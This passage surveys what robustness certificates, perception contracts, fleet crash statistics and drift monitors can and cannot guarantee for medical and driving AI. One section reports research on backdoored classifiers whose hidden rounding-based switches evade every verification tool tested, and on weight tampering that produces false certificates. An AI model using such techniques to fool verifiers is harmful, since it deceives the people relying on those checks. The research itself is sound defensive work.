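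They tested the combined correction on intensive-care records, with one hospital as the source and three others whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. When they simulated both the outcomes and the doctors' testing decisions, so that the true error rates were known, the combined correction had the least bias at all three. They then used real laboratory results, including markers of heart damage and low blood oxygen. For one marker of heart strain, correcting only for who was tested gave a much lower estimated error rate at two of the hospitals than the combined correction did. Nobody can check which estimate was closer to the true rate, because the untested patients have no results.

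The method needs overlap between the hospitals, and every type of patient must have had some chance of being tested. It also assumes that there is no concept shift and that the recorded features explain who was tested, neither of which can be confirmed from the data. For example, a doctor may order a test because a patient looks pale, even though the record doesn't mention it. The tested patients are then sicker than untested patients with identical records. In simulations of this kind, every method Ulichney and Coston tried became more biased as the hidden factor grew stronger. A hospital can avoid relying on the assumption about recorded features by also testing a small random sample of patients, where this is safe and the patients agree.

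## Why can a valid certificate fail to protect a deployed system?

The guarantees in the previous section fail when an assumption about the new hospital or road is wrong. Even a certificate that holds can leave a patient or pedestrian unprotected, because the certified property is narrower than what the hospital or carmaker needs.

### Stable but wrong

Suppose the constant classifier of Cullen and colleagues answers "no pneumonia" 75 percent of the time, whatever the X-ray. With σ = 0.25, the smoothing formula gives every X-ray a certified radius of 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.75), or 0.17. Each of these certificates is valid, but the smoothed classifier misses every case of pneumonia. If nine patients in ten are healthy, its certified accuracy is still 90 percent at every radius up to 0.17.

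An image that an attacker has already altered can still receive a certificate. Researchers usually compute radii for clean test images with known labels, so the radius shows how far an attacker would have to move the image to cause an error. In deployment, the image may already have been altered, and the radius is then measured from the altered version. Suppose an X-ray of a tumour lies 0.2 from a flat border between "tumour" and "no tumour", and an attacker moves it 0.5 straight across. The altered X-ray lies 0.3 beyond the border, so an ideal method would certify "no tumour" with a radius of 0.3, compared with 0.2 for the original.

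Attackers often make the smallest change that works, which leaves the image close to a decision boundary. A small certified radius may therefore be a sign of an attack, but Cullen and colleagues stress that no theorem supports this. They also point out that certificates can help attackers, since someone who sees a radius of 0.2 can skip smaller changes. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

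The best reply is that the certificate for the received image can also cover the original. If attackers can change an image by at most ε, and the received image has a certified radius above ε, then the original lies inside that radius and would have received the same label. The hospital can conclude that no attack changed the label, although the model may have been wrong about the original too. This reasoning requires a reliable value for ε. In the example above, a hospital that assumed a limit of 0.1 would have trusted the altered film.

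### What a radius means in physical terms

Massena and colleagues certified most pixels of their street scenes at a radius of 0.1. Everyday changes can exceed this radius: sensor noise and brightening the whole image by one 8-bit level both have an ℓ2 size of about 7. An 8-bit image file cannot record a smaller uniform brightening, so the certificate does not cover any uniform brightening.

| Change to a 1024 × 1024 colour image | ℓ2 size | Multiple of a 0.1 radius |
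|---|---|---|
| One pixel turns from black to white | 1.7 | 17 |
| Every value rises by one level | 7.0 | 70 |
| An edge 100 pixels long, with half the full contrast, moves by one pixel | 8.7 | 87 |
| Two frames of the same scene, each with random noise of about one level | 9.8 | 98 |
| A white sticker of 10 × 10 pixels covers a black surface | 17 | 173 |
| The image brightens by 5 percent of the full range | 89 | 887 |

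A certificate for one frame from a parked car would therefore not cover the next frame, even if nothing in the scene had moved. The label may well stay the same under the changes in the table, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

The radius is also hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the images in the dataset are. Cullen and colleagues note that a radius of 2 might contain all the other images in a dataset or none of them. A carmaker could compare the radius with the distance between two recordings of the same street.

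Certificates for transformations measure changes in quantities such as rotation angle instead of pixel distances. DeformRS, a smoothing method, provides them for rotation, shifts, scaling and some more general distortions. Suppose it classifies copies of an image rotated by angles drawn uniformly from −20 to 20 degrees, and 95 percent of the copies are assigned to one class and 5 percent to another. Rotating the original image by δ degrees shifts this range by δ, which changes at most δ/40 of the copies. In the worst case, all of that share moves from the first class to the second, reducing the lead of 0.9 by δ/20. The first class therefore stays ahead until δ reaches 20 × 0.9, or 18 degrees.

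The 18 degrees are only approximate for a film that is already tilted when it reaches the model, because of the interpolation problem described earlier. Engineers can also certify only changes they thought of in advance.

### Certified accuracy in a new place

Certified accuracy is an average over test images, so it can fall when the images change. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) tested this on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained smoothed classifiers on three of the styles and certified them on the fourth. The average certified radius for pixel changes was only about 6 percent smaller in the unseen style.

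Visual similarity did not predict how well robustness carried over. It carried over best to photographs, which differed most from the other styles by a standard measure. The average radius against shifts was larger for photographs than for the styles in the training data. A hospital therefore can't assume that certificates will carry over just because its slides resemble the developer's.

The loss was larger in medicine. Alhamoud and colleagues trained a model on tissue images from four hospitals in the Camelyon17 collection and certified it on images from a fifth. Certified accuracy for pixel changes fell four times as much as on PACS. They also attacked networks directly, with changes of up to two brightness levels to each pixel value. The table includes their results for TerraIncognita, a set of animal photographs from automatic cameras, where the test photographs came from a location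 absent from training.

| Images and training | Ordinary accuracy, familiar sites | Ordinary accuracy, new site | Accuracy under attack, familiar sites | Accuracy under attack, new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, ordinary training | 97.5% | 93.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Tissue, adversarial training | 95.3% | 91.4% | 83.3% | 61.0% |
| Animals, adversarial training | 71.6% | 27.5% | 52.9% | 4.0% |

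The adversarially trained model's ordinary accuracy on tissue fell by 4 points at the new hospital, but its accuracy under attack fell by 22 points. A hospital that checked only ordinary accuracy would have thought the model had transferred well.

Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that robustness carries over to new domains. The results on PACS fit that conclusion, but robustness almost disappeared at the new wildlife camera, and a new camera location is closer to what a car encounters in another city. Certified accuracy for that network also cannot exceed 4 percent, because no sound method can certify an image on which an attack succeeds.

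If a hospital certifies each new film as it arrives, each proof will be as valid as it was for the developer's films. But the share of films that receive a certificate may change, and so may the share of certified predictions that are correct. The hospital can measure the first share without knowing the correct labels, and that share is an upper limit on its certified accuracy.

### Rounding, compression and preprocessing

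The sum 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 shows how the rounding errors from the verification contests arise. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so the result is 0. The result is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, or in 32-bit arithmetic if the chip does the subtraction first. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that such errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantees.

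In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built a hidden switch that makes a handwritten-digit classifier give wrong answers. The switch relies on a sum whose rounded result depends on how the computer calculates it. One version was 98.11 percent accurate when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time and 0.11 percent accurate when it handled them one at a time, because the batch size changed the order of addition. Another version reacted to the difference between 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic.

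Szász and colleagues then ran eight verification tools, one of them in three configurations, on the sabotaged networks. Every tool missed both the 32-bit/64-bit switch and the hardest of the three switches based on the order of addition. Exact arithmetic inside the verifier would not have helped, because the deployed network would still round. The hardest switch never activated in the eight software and hardware settings they tried, but a verifier must allow for every possible order unless the setting is specified in advance.

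These networks were deliberately built to mislead, so they do not show how often rounding invalidates certificates for ordinary networks. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) searched for false certificates in three normally trained image classifiers and found them only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. At the radii researchers normally use for these models, 0.14 to 0.3, attacks on the certified test images found none.

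Murray then tampered with the digit classifier by adding a million to every neuron in its last hidden layer and cancelling the effect at the output. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but on a real chip, rounding such large values erases the small differences between classes. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For a similarly altered classifier of small colour photographs, at least 370 certificates were false, or 7.9 percent. Rounding is therefore a serious concern for a hospital that downloads weights from a stranger, though a minor one if it trained its own 32-bit model. Rounding also matters more in 16-bit arithmetic, where Murray found false certificates at radii of up to about 0.009.

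Murray's remedy requires the gap between the top two scores to exceed the usual Lipschitz limit plus a proved bound on the rounding error. In 32-bit arithmetic, this lowered certified accuracy from 95.4 to 95.3 percent for digits and from 36.0 to 27.5 percent for colour photographs. In 64-bit arithmetic, it caused no loss of certified accuracy. The check takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, but it cannot certify anything in 16-bit arithmetic and does not model special-purpose chips.

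Szász and colleagues expect that any practical solution will need strong assumptions about the deployed system, such as a fixed order of operations and a known precision. A carmaker that installs the same chip and software in every car could meet these assumptions, but a routine software update at a hospital might break them.

Compression raises a similar problem. To fit a network onto a car's computer, developers may remove some of its weights or store them with fewer bits. This changes the function the network computes, so the original certificates no longer apply. Engineers can verify the compressed network directly or prove a limit on how far its scores differ from the original ones. If no score differs by more than 0.1, the gap of 0.82 in the earlier Lipschitz example could shrink by up to 0.2, which would reduce the certified radius from 0.58 to 0.44. Murray notes that existing methods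 for comparing two networks in this way assume exact arithmetic for both.

Certificates usually apply to the image that enters the network, which differs from the one the camera recorded. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) describes a lane-keeping system that crops each image, corrects lens distortion and resizes the result before passing it to the network. Such steps can make a change to the image larger or smaller. If software divides every pixel value by 0.25, a change of 0.025 in the camera image becomes 0.1 at the network. Averaging blocks of 2 × 2 pixels at least halves the size of any change.

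With smoothing, an engineer can make the certified radius apply to the camera image by adding the noise to that image and treating the preprocessing and the network as one classifier.

### How errors build up in a car or a clinic

Several small errors can combine to cause a crash. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry and can brake at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs 33.3 metres to stop. The planner starts to brake when the estimated distance is 40 metres. If the camera model overestimates distance by 10 percent, the true distance is then 36.4 metres, which is enough. If the tracker also waits five frames to confirm the detection, the car travels another 3.3 metres before it brakes. That leaves 33.0 metres, so the car hits the lorry. Neither fault alone would have caused the crash, and the label "lorry" may have been stable and correct throughout.

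Errors can also feed back through the steering, because each decision affects what the camera captures next. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated car in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road, drifting towards the middle. The network detected only two lanes and placed the car in the left one, so the controller held its course instead of steering right. This mistake was tolerable at low speed but unsafe at a higher speed.

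In a clinic, the result depends on how the radiologist uses the model. Suppose that among 1,000 patients with cancer, the model misses 50 and a radiologist working alone would miss 100. If their errors are independent and the radiologist reads every film, only about 5 patients are missed by both. Now suppose 40 of the model's 50 misses carry a certificate, and the radiologist stops reading films marked "no cancer, certified". All 40 cancers go undetected, and the radiologist misses about one of the other ten. Total misses rise from about 5 to about 41, although the model and its certificates have not changed.

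Cullen and colleagues warn that people who believe a model is guaranteed may neglect other protection, in response to the objection that a partial guarantee is still better than none. This is plausible, but they present it only as a risk and call for research into how users understand certificates.

### Proving perception and control safe together

Hsieh and colleagues observe that a vehicle moves smoothly and can tolerate an occasional misclassification, so a proof about the whole system may succeed even when a proof about the network alone fails. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois has developed such proofs for lane tracking and aircraft landing. The magazine Nautilus compares the idea to driving with a faulty speedometer. A driver who knows that the speedometer is never wrong by more than 5 miles per hour can avoid speeding by keeping the needle 5 below the limit.

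The group calls its version of the 5-mile limit a perception contract. For each true position of the vehicle, the contract gives the set of estimates that the network is allowed to return. Astorga and colleagues construct one for lane tracking in four steps:

1. They assume perfect perception and prove that the controller always keeps the car within a set of safe states, called an invariant.
2. They place a simulated car at known positions, run the network on the camera images and record how far its estimates are from the truth.
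3. They search for a contract that includes the recorded safe estimates, and use a solver to check that no permitted estimate can take the car out of the invariant.
4. They test on new images whether the network keeps to the contract.

Only the first and third steps involve proof. The fourth must rely on testing because no formula defines every image a camera might record from a given position.

Astorga and colleagues used 24,144 simulated images of three types of road, by day and at dawn, and divided the car's possible positions and angles into 40 regions. Even with a looser requirement near the middle of the lane, 10 regions contained images that led the controller to break the invariant. When the car was at the edge of the road and pointing outwards, the network often failed and the controller drove off the road. In the other 30 regions, the researchers always found a contract for a car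 moving at constant speed. On 800 new simulated drives, these contracts correctly separated safe from unsafe estimates 99.9 percent of the time. The safety proof therefore covers only a car that stays where such a contract holds.

In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to an aircraft that uses a camera to land from 2.3 kilometres away. They fitted a curve to the network's typical estimate at each true position, then set an error limit around the curve wide enough to include a chosen share of the estimates. They wanted at least 90 percent of estimates to fall within the limit, with a one-percentage-point allowance for sampling error and 99.9 percent confidence. The formula ln(1/0.001)/(2 × 0.01²) gives about 34,500 samples, and they used 40,000.

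Whenever the safety proof failed, the algorithm removed some lighting conditions and refitted the limit. After 12 rounds the proof succeeded, with 92.4 percent of the samples inside the limit. The excluded conditions included much of the dim light and one range of sun angles where glare hid the runway's features. All 30 simulated landings in the remaining conditions stayed within the required path, while 8 of 10 in the excluded conditions did not.

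The proof assumes that every estimate falls within the limit. In those 30 landings, 410 of about 30,000 estimates fell outside it, an average of about 14 per landing. The aircraft still landed safely, probably because a brief error hardly moves it, but the theorem does not cover those landings. On their own, 30 safe landings show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is at most 9.5 percent. If engineers don't know how errors cluster, they would need each estimate to have a 99.999 percent chance of being within the limit to be 99 percent sure that all 1,000 estimates in a landing are. The stated confidence is also slightly too high because the algorithm fits and checks the limit on the same samples.

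*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a later version, uses Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports in different light and snow. It finds conditions in which the aircraft provably settles to within 3.6 metres of its planned path, again provided the error limit holds.

These contracts start from the vehicle's true position, which is unknown on the road. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) therefore start from the network's estimate, work out which true states could have produced it, and have the car act on the most dangerous one. If the true gap could be anywhere from 22 to 33 metres when the network estimates 30, the car brakes as if it were 22. In simulated rain, fog and other conditions, this prevented 33 of 45 safety violations and lengthened the corrected drives by only 2.8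 percent on average. Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 failures to cases where the learned error limit did not hold.

Other researchers obtain the error limit differently or do without one. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses conformal prediction to set a limit that varies with the vehicle's state. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) replaces the camera with a network that generates an image for each state, so that a tool can follow every step from position to image to braking. One of its test cases is a braking system in the CARLA driving simulator. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also varies the image for a given state, to represent differences the state does not determine. The proofs in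 these last two papers depend on how closely the generated images match those from the real camera.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the landing contract makes sense only if the images seen in deployment come from the same distribution as the samples. Fog would invalidate a limit learned only from changes in light. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) responds to unfamiliar images by widening the error margin as the network becomes less certain, but it offers only empirical evidence that this keeps the system safe.

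Random sampling is also very unlikely to find deliberate attacks. If a particular sticker on the road shifted the lane estimate by a metre, the 24,144 randomly generated images would almost certainly not include it. The learned limit would then be too small, and the solver would still report the car as safe.

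## How much testing and monitoring does a statistical guarantee take?

Many of the guarantees described so far depend on a random sample, and the simplest sample to analyse is one with no failures. If a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, it completes n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which this probability equals 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

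p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.00. A thousand trials without a failure therefore support a claim of at most 3 failures per 1,000. With one failure the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and with two to about 6.3/n.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that p never changes, and that the trials come from the conditions in which the system will be used. Frames from the same drive violate the first assumption. If engineers take m frames from each drive and the errors on two frames of one drive have correlation r, then n frames provide roughly as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent frames. With 100 frames from each of 100 drives and a correlation of 0.5, the 10,000 frames are equivalent to about 200 independent ones. If there are no failures, the upper limit on p is then about 1.5 percent instead of 0.03 percent.

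### Miles needed to compare death rates

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this calculation to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. For reported injuries, the same calculation gives only 3.9 million miles, which the same fleet would cover in two months.

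A real fleet will eventually be involved in a fatal crash, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage needed to show that an imperfect fleet is safer than human drivers. If λ₀ is the human death rate and λ the fleet's, the mileage is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(λ₀ − λ))².

The 1.645 limits the chance of a false claim to 5 percent, and the 0.842 gives a safer fleet an 80 percent chance of proving it is safer. A fleet with a death rate 20 percent below the human rate would need to drive 11 billion miles to have that chance. With 5 billion miles it would have a 50 percent chance, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calculates that about 43 people would die over that distance.

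A much safer fleet needs far fewer miles. If its death rate were a fifth of the human rate, about 580 million miles would be enough. It could have up to two deaths over that distance and still prove the claim, and it would have an 87 percent chance of having no more than two.

### What driverless fleets have recorded

Waymo publishes the most complete record. Its *Safety Impact* page reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas through June 2026. It compares the fleet's crash rates with those of human drivers in the same places.

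| Outcome, per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Crash in which any vehicle's airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row implies about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. An exact 95 percent interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so even the upper end is about 85 percent below the human benchmark. The count could be slightly too low, because Waymo uses the police report to classify a crash as serious and marks the outcome "unknown" if it cannot obtain the report.

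Waymo's total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it is still too low to show that the fleet's death rate is below the national rate. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected over that distance. Even with no deaths, the upper limit on the fleet's rate would be 1.10, just above the national rate. Waymo considers its mileage too low for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes and does not report them separately.

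The comparison also depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is close to Kalra and Paddock's national figure of 0.77 reported injuries per million miles, but the national figure includes motorway driving and leaves out unreported injuries. Waymo's benchmark covers the kinds of city street where its cars drive, gives more weight to the districts where they drive most, and adjusts for the 32 percent of injury crashes not reported to the police.

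The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, independently studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026). Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report even minor scrapes that human drivers usually don't report, so the researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 such crashes for driverless Waymo cars, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. Given the chance variation in a count of 64, the reduction could be anywhere from about 59 to 75 percent. Injury crashes were 81 percent less frequent, which agrees well with Waymo's own figure, although the mileage in both studies comes from Waymo.

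Other driverless companies do not publish their mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. The results also describe only the conditions in which Waymo has driven. Its cities have little snow, and according to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. A low crash rate also reflects the whole system, including the planner, several kinds of sensor and remote staff, so it does not establish how often the camera model misses a pedestrian.

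### A new release or a new city

Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases to get enough data, so its crash rates are averages over versions, many of which it no longer uses. A new release starts with no miles of its own, and it would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash before Waymo could show that its rate of such crashes is below the human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles. An 80 percent chance of detecting that a release had doubled the fleet's rate of injury crashes would take roughly 15 million miles.

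*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that test miles support a reliability claim only for the software version used to drive them. It says evidence from earlier versions is especially hard to reuse for machine-learning components, because engineers cannot explain what retraining changed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) likewise limits its results to periods without significant changes to the software or environment.

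A new city causes the same difficulty even if the software doesn't change. Waymo reports 100 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers in three areas, but the strength of that evidence varies with the mileage in each.

| Area | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of none at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | Below 0.01% |
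| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | About 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | About 15% |

In Atlanta, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a one-in-seven chance of a clean record. The case that the cars are safer than human drivers there therefore rests mostly on the belief that they perform in Atlanta as they do elsewhere.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes a way to give partial weight to evidence from an earlier context. Its example is a car that has driven in a city through the winter and will now drive there in summer. The assessor is 80 percent confident that the probability of failure per driving scenario is at most 1 in 10,000 in each season, and 90 percent confident that it is no higher in summer than in winter. The method then finds the prior belief, among all those consistent with these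 statements, that gives the least confidence that the summer failure probability is below 1 in 1,000.

With 200 summer scenarios completed without failure, the reported confidence is 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios raises it to 89.9 percent, so they replace an estimated 120 summer scenarios. The gain levels off as the assessor adds more winter scenarios, because they don't remove the doubt about whether the system performs at least as well in summer as in winter.

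The exact percentages look too high for a worst case. An assessor could assign 80 percent probability to a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and 20 percent to a rate just above 1 in 1,000. This fits all the statements, but it gives only 83 percent confidence after 200 summer scenarios and no winter ones. The example also assumes the software doesn't change, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates to future work.

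### Finding enough patients with the disease

The number of patients who have the disease usually limits testing in medicine. If a model finds 190 of 200 cancers, its measured sensitivity is 95 percent, and the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95 percent interval for its true sensitivity is 91.0 to 97.6 percent. These limits correspond to true miss rates of 9.0 and 2.4 percent. At a miss rate of 9.0 percent, the model would have a 2.5 percent chance of missing 10 or fewer of the 200 cancers, and at 2.4 percent it would have the same chance of missing 10 or more.

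If 1 percent of the people screened have cancer, a hospital must screen about 20,000 to find 200 cases. To be 95 percent sure of finding at least 200, it should plan for about 22,400. It also needs a reliable diagnosis for the patients the model cleared, or it will not discover the cancers the model missed. Collecting known cancers from an archive is much quicker, but archived cases may be more obvious than those among people being screened.

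The interval applies to the average patient in the study. Suppose the 200 cancers came from five scanners, 40 from each, and the model found 38 of the 40 on one of them. The interval for that scanner alone is 83.1 to 99.4 percent. If the hospital wants 95 percent confidence that all five intervals are correct, it can calculate each at 99 percent confidence, which reduces the lower limit for this scanner to 79 percent.

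Priye and colleagues calculated sample sizes for models that may abstain. These also apply to sensitivity, because the binomial formula is the same. The table assumes a true sensitivity of 95 percent, groups of equal size, and disease in 1 percent of patients. It also assumes that the hospital wants to prove a sensitivity of at least 90 percent in every group, with an 80 percent chance of success in each.

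| Groups | Diseased patients per group | Diseased patients in total | Patients to screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179 | 179 | 17,900 |
| 5 | 287 | 1,435 | 143,500 |
| 50 | 450 | 22,500 | 2.25 million |

The number of test samples needed per group grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of groups. The total increases mostly because each group needs its own samples. A manufacturer that sells to hospitals with many scanner models can rarely collect enough samples for each model, so it has to assume that some scanners are similar enough to share a bound.

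### Scenario tests and simulators

Carmakers avoid waiting for rare events by staging them on a test track or in a simulator. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, explain how such tests can support a failure rate on the road. Engineers divide driving into types of scenario, estimate the failure probability θᵢ for each type i, and weight it by that type's share of real driving, wᵢ:

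probability of failure per scenario = Σ wᵢθᵢ.

Suppose a car fails in 5 percent of cases where another vehicle cuts in during heavy rain, and in 1 of every 100,000 other scenarios. If rainy cut-ins make up 0.1 percent of driving scenarios, the overall failure rate is about 6 in 100,000. If they make up 0.5 percent, it is about 26 in 100,000. Testing every type of scenario without accounting for how often each occurs cannot show which rate applies.

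Staged scenarios can also find faults more slowly than ordinary driving. Suppose a fault causes a failure in 1 of every 1,000 scenarios on the road, always in the same type of scenario. In 2,000 random scenarios, testers would miss it 14 percent of the time. Suppose they instead run 20 tests on each of 100 types. If the faulty type makes up 0.5 percent of driving, the car fails in a fifth of the scenarios of that type, and the testers miss the fault only about 1 percent of the time. If the type makes up 10 percent of driving, the car fails in only 1 percent of them, and the testers miss the fault 82 percent of the time.

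A simulator adds another source of error. Zhao and colleagues divide the gap between simulated and road results into sampling error in the simulation, sampling error on the road, and the simulator's bias. Running more simulations reduces only the sampling error in the simulation.

In one illustration, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4 percent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 percent). The simulator passes if there is at least 95 percent confidence that the two rates differ by less than 2 percentage points. The calculated confidence is 83 percent, so the simulator fails. After engineers improve it, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs and passes. A further 50,000 runs give a 95 percent interval of 2.69 to 2.98 percent for the near-miss rate.

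That narrow interval applies only to the simulated rate. The 500 road scenarios alone are compatible with a real rate from about 2 to 5.4 percent, and a simulator tuned to match them may reproduce their sampling error. The problem is worse for rare failures. To show from road data alone that a simulator's failure rate is within one in a million of the real one, engineers would need about 3 million road scenarios without a failure, which would already establish the low real rate without the simulator. To apply a very low simulated rate to the road, they must assume that a simulator accurate for common events is also accurate for crashes, or support this with evidence about its physics and sensor models.

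Simulation is more useful when engineers can run the same scenes in both reality and simulation. In the simplest version, they average the simulated results over many scenes, then add the average difference (real minus simulated) on the paired scenes. Only this correction requires real data, and it cancels any constant error in the simulator. In *Sim2Val* (2025), 138 paired scenes from intersections and 781 additional simulated ones gave as narrow an interval as 807 real scenes alone. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies the same principle to robots.

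The *Sim2Val* result was for the closest distance to another object, where real and simulated values had a correlation of 0.995. The simulator had reconstructed the same scenes from recorded drives. Real and simulated results would probably correlate less well for a rare yes-or-no event such as a crash, so the method would save less testing. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) stresses that such methods do not provide a general confidence score for simulation. It recommends checking how often simulated and physical tests give the same pass-or-fail result, including in cases close to the pass mark.

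*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study at several companies, found that the companies decide whether to release a system by combining requirements, measurements, benchmarks and engineering judgement, with no universal threshold.

### Testing repeatedly without false alarms

A model that passes before release still needs monitoring, because its inputs or the correct answers for them may change. If a hospital tests every month whether accuracy has fallen, and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46 percent in a year and 95 percent in five years. Testing all the accumulated data each time does not solve the problem, because an ordinary test repeated indefinitely is certain to give a false alarm eventually.

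One remedy is to fix the number of reviews in advance and divide the permitted error among them, as *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) does. With 60 monthly reviews, each can have a false-alarm rate of only 0.08 percent, so accuracy has to fall by 3.1 standard errors instead of 1.6 to trigger an alarm. The method uses a window of recent cases, and its guarantee about delay starts from the first review whose window lies entirely after the change. With a window of 500 patients and a review every 100, that review can come up to 599 patients after the change.

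A test martingale allows a check after every patient, with no fixed end. It is a series of bets against the claim that the model is still good enough. Suppose the claim is that the model errs on at most 10 percent of patients. The betting money starts at 1 unit, doubles after each error and is multiplied by 8/9 after each correct answer. At an error rate of exactly 10 percent, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the bet is fair. At a lower error rate, the bet loses money on average. If the hospital raises an alarm when the money reaches 20, Ville's inequality guarantees that the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, or 5 percent, however long monitoring continues.

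The delay depends strongly on how bad the model has become. At a true error rate of 20 percent, the logarithm of the money grows by an average of 0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln(8/9), or 0.044, per patient. It takes about 67 patients to reach ln 20, or 3.0. At 30 percent it takes about 24 patients, and at 15 percent about 780.

To build a confidence sequence, the hospital runs such a game for every possible error rate and keeps the rates whose games have not yet reached 20. These rates form an interval that the hospital can update after each patient. As long as the true rate stays constant, there is a 95 percent chance that the interval contains it at every update. At any single update, the interval is wider than an ordinary confidence interval.

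In the simple game, a long good period uses up the money. If the model errs on 5 percent of the first 500 patients and 20 percent of those after, the monitor needs about 940 further patients, instead of 67, to raise an alarm. Newer methods therefore keep some money in reserve for bets that start later.

*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) measured how much this helps. When the change came at the start, a monitor that restarts its bets raised the alarm after a median of 12 observations, and another betting strategy did so after 11. When the change came after 600 observations, the median delays after the change were 26 and 43 observations. Both detected every change and raised no false alarms. A bettor who knew the best strategy in advance needed 6 observations in the two settings where the change came before the 600th observation.

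### Which change did the alarm detect?

The delays in that experiment are for conformal test martingales, which track the winnings from a simulated bet that the data are not in random order. The monitor scores how unusual each new observation is and, as in conformal prediction, ranks the score among the earlier ones. A run of high ranks, which would be unlikely if nothing had changed, increases the winnings. If the score uses only the image, the method needs no labels, but an alarm then shows only that the images have changed.

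An input alarm can go off when accuracy hasn't changed, for example because a new scanner produces slightly brighter films that the model reads just as well. It can also miss a drop in accuracy, as in the earlier example of two hospitals that label the same shadow differently. In Lee's supply-chain study, the strength of the shift alarms was almost unrelated to how much coverage the prediction sets had lost. An input alarm is therefore a reason to collect labels, but the lack of one is not evidence that the model still works.

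Accuracy alarms need correct labels, which arrive later than the inputs. Suppose a hospital reads 100 X-rays a day, one of which shows cancer. An input monitor that needs 43 X-rays can detect a new scanner within half a day. If the model's miss rate rises to 20 percent, the betting monitor described above needs about 67 cancers to detect the change, which takes more than two months. If biopsy results take another six weeks, the total is over 100 days. Cancers that the model missed may take even longer to find, so the first labels can make the model look more accurate than it is.

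Cars can sometimes obtain labels within seconds. When a car comes close to a lorry, its sensors can measure the distance accurately and check the estimate made from further away. This check does not reveal a pedestrian the system never detected.

A hospital can also label a small random sample and use a second model to predict the errors on the remaining cases. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) builds a sequential test this way. The test averages the predicted errors over all the cases and uses the labelled sample to correct the bias in that average, much as paired scenes correct a simulator. It is designed to raise an alarm when performance falls too far, but not when the inputs change harmlessly.

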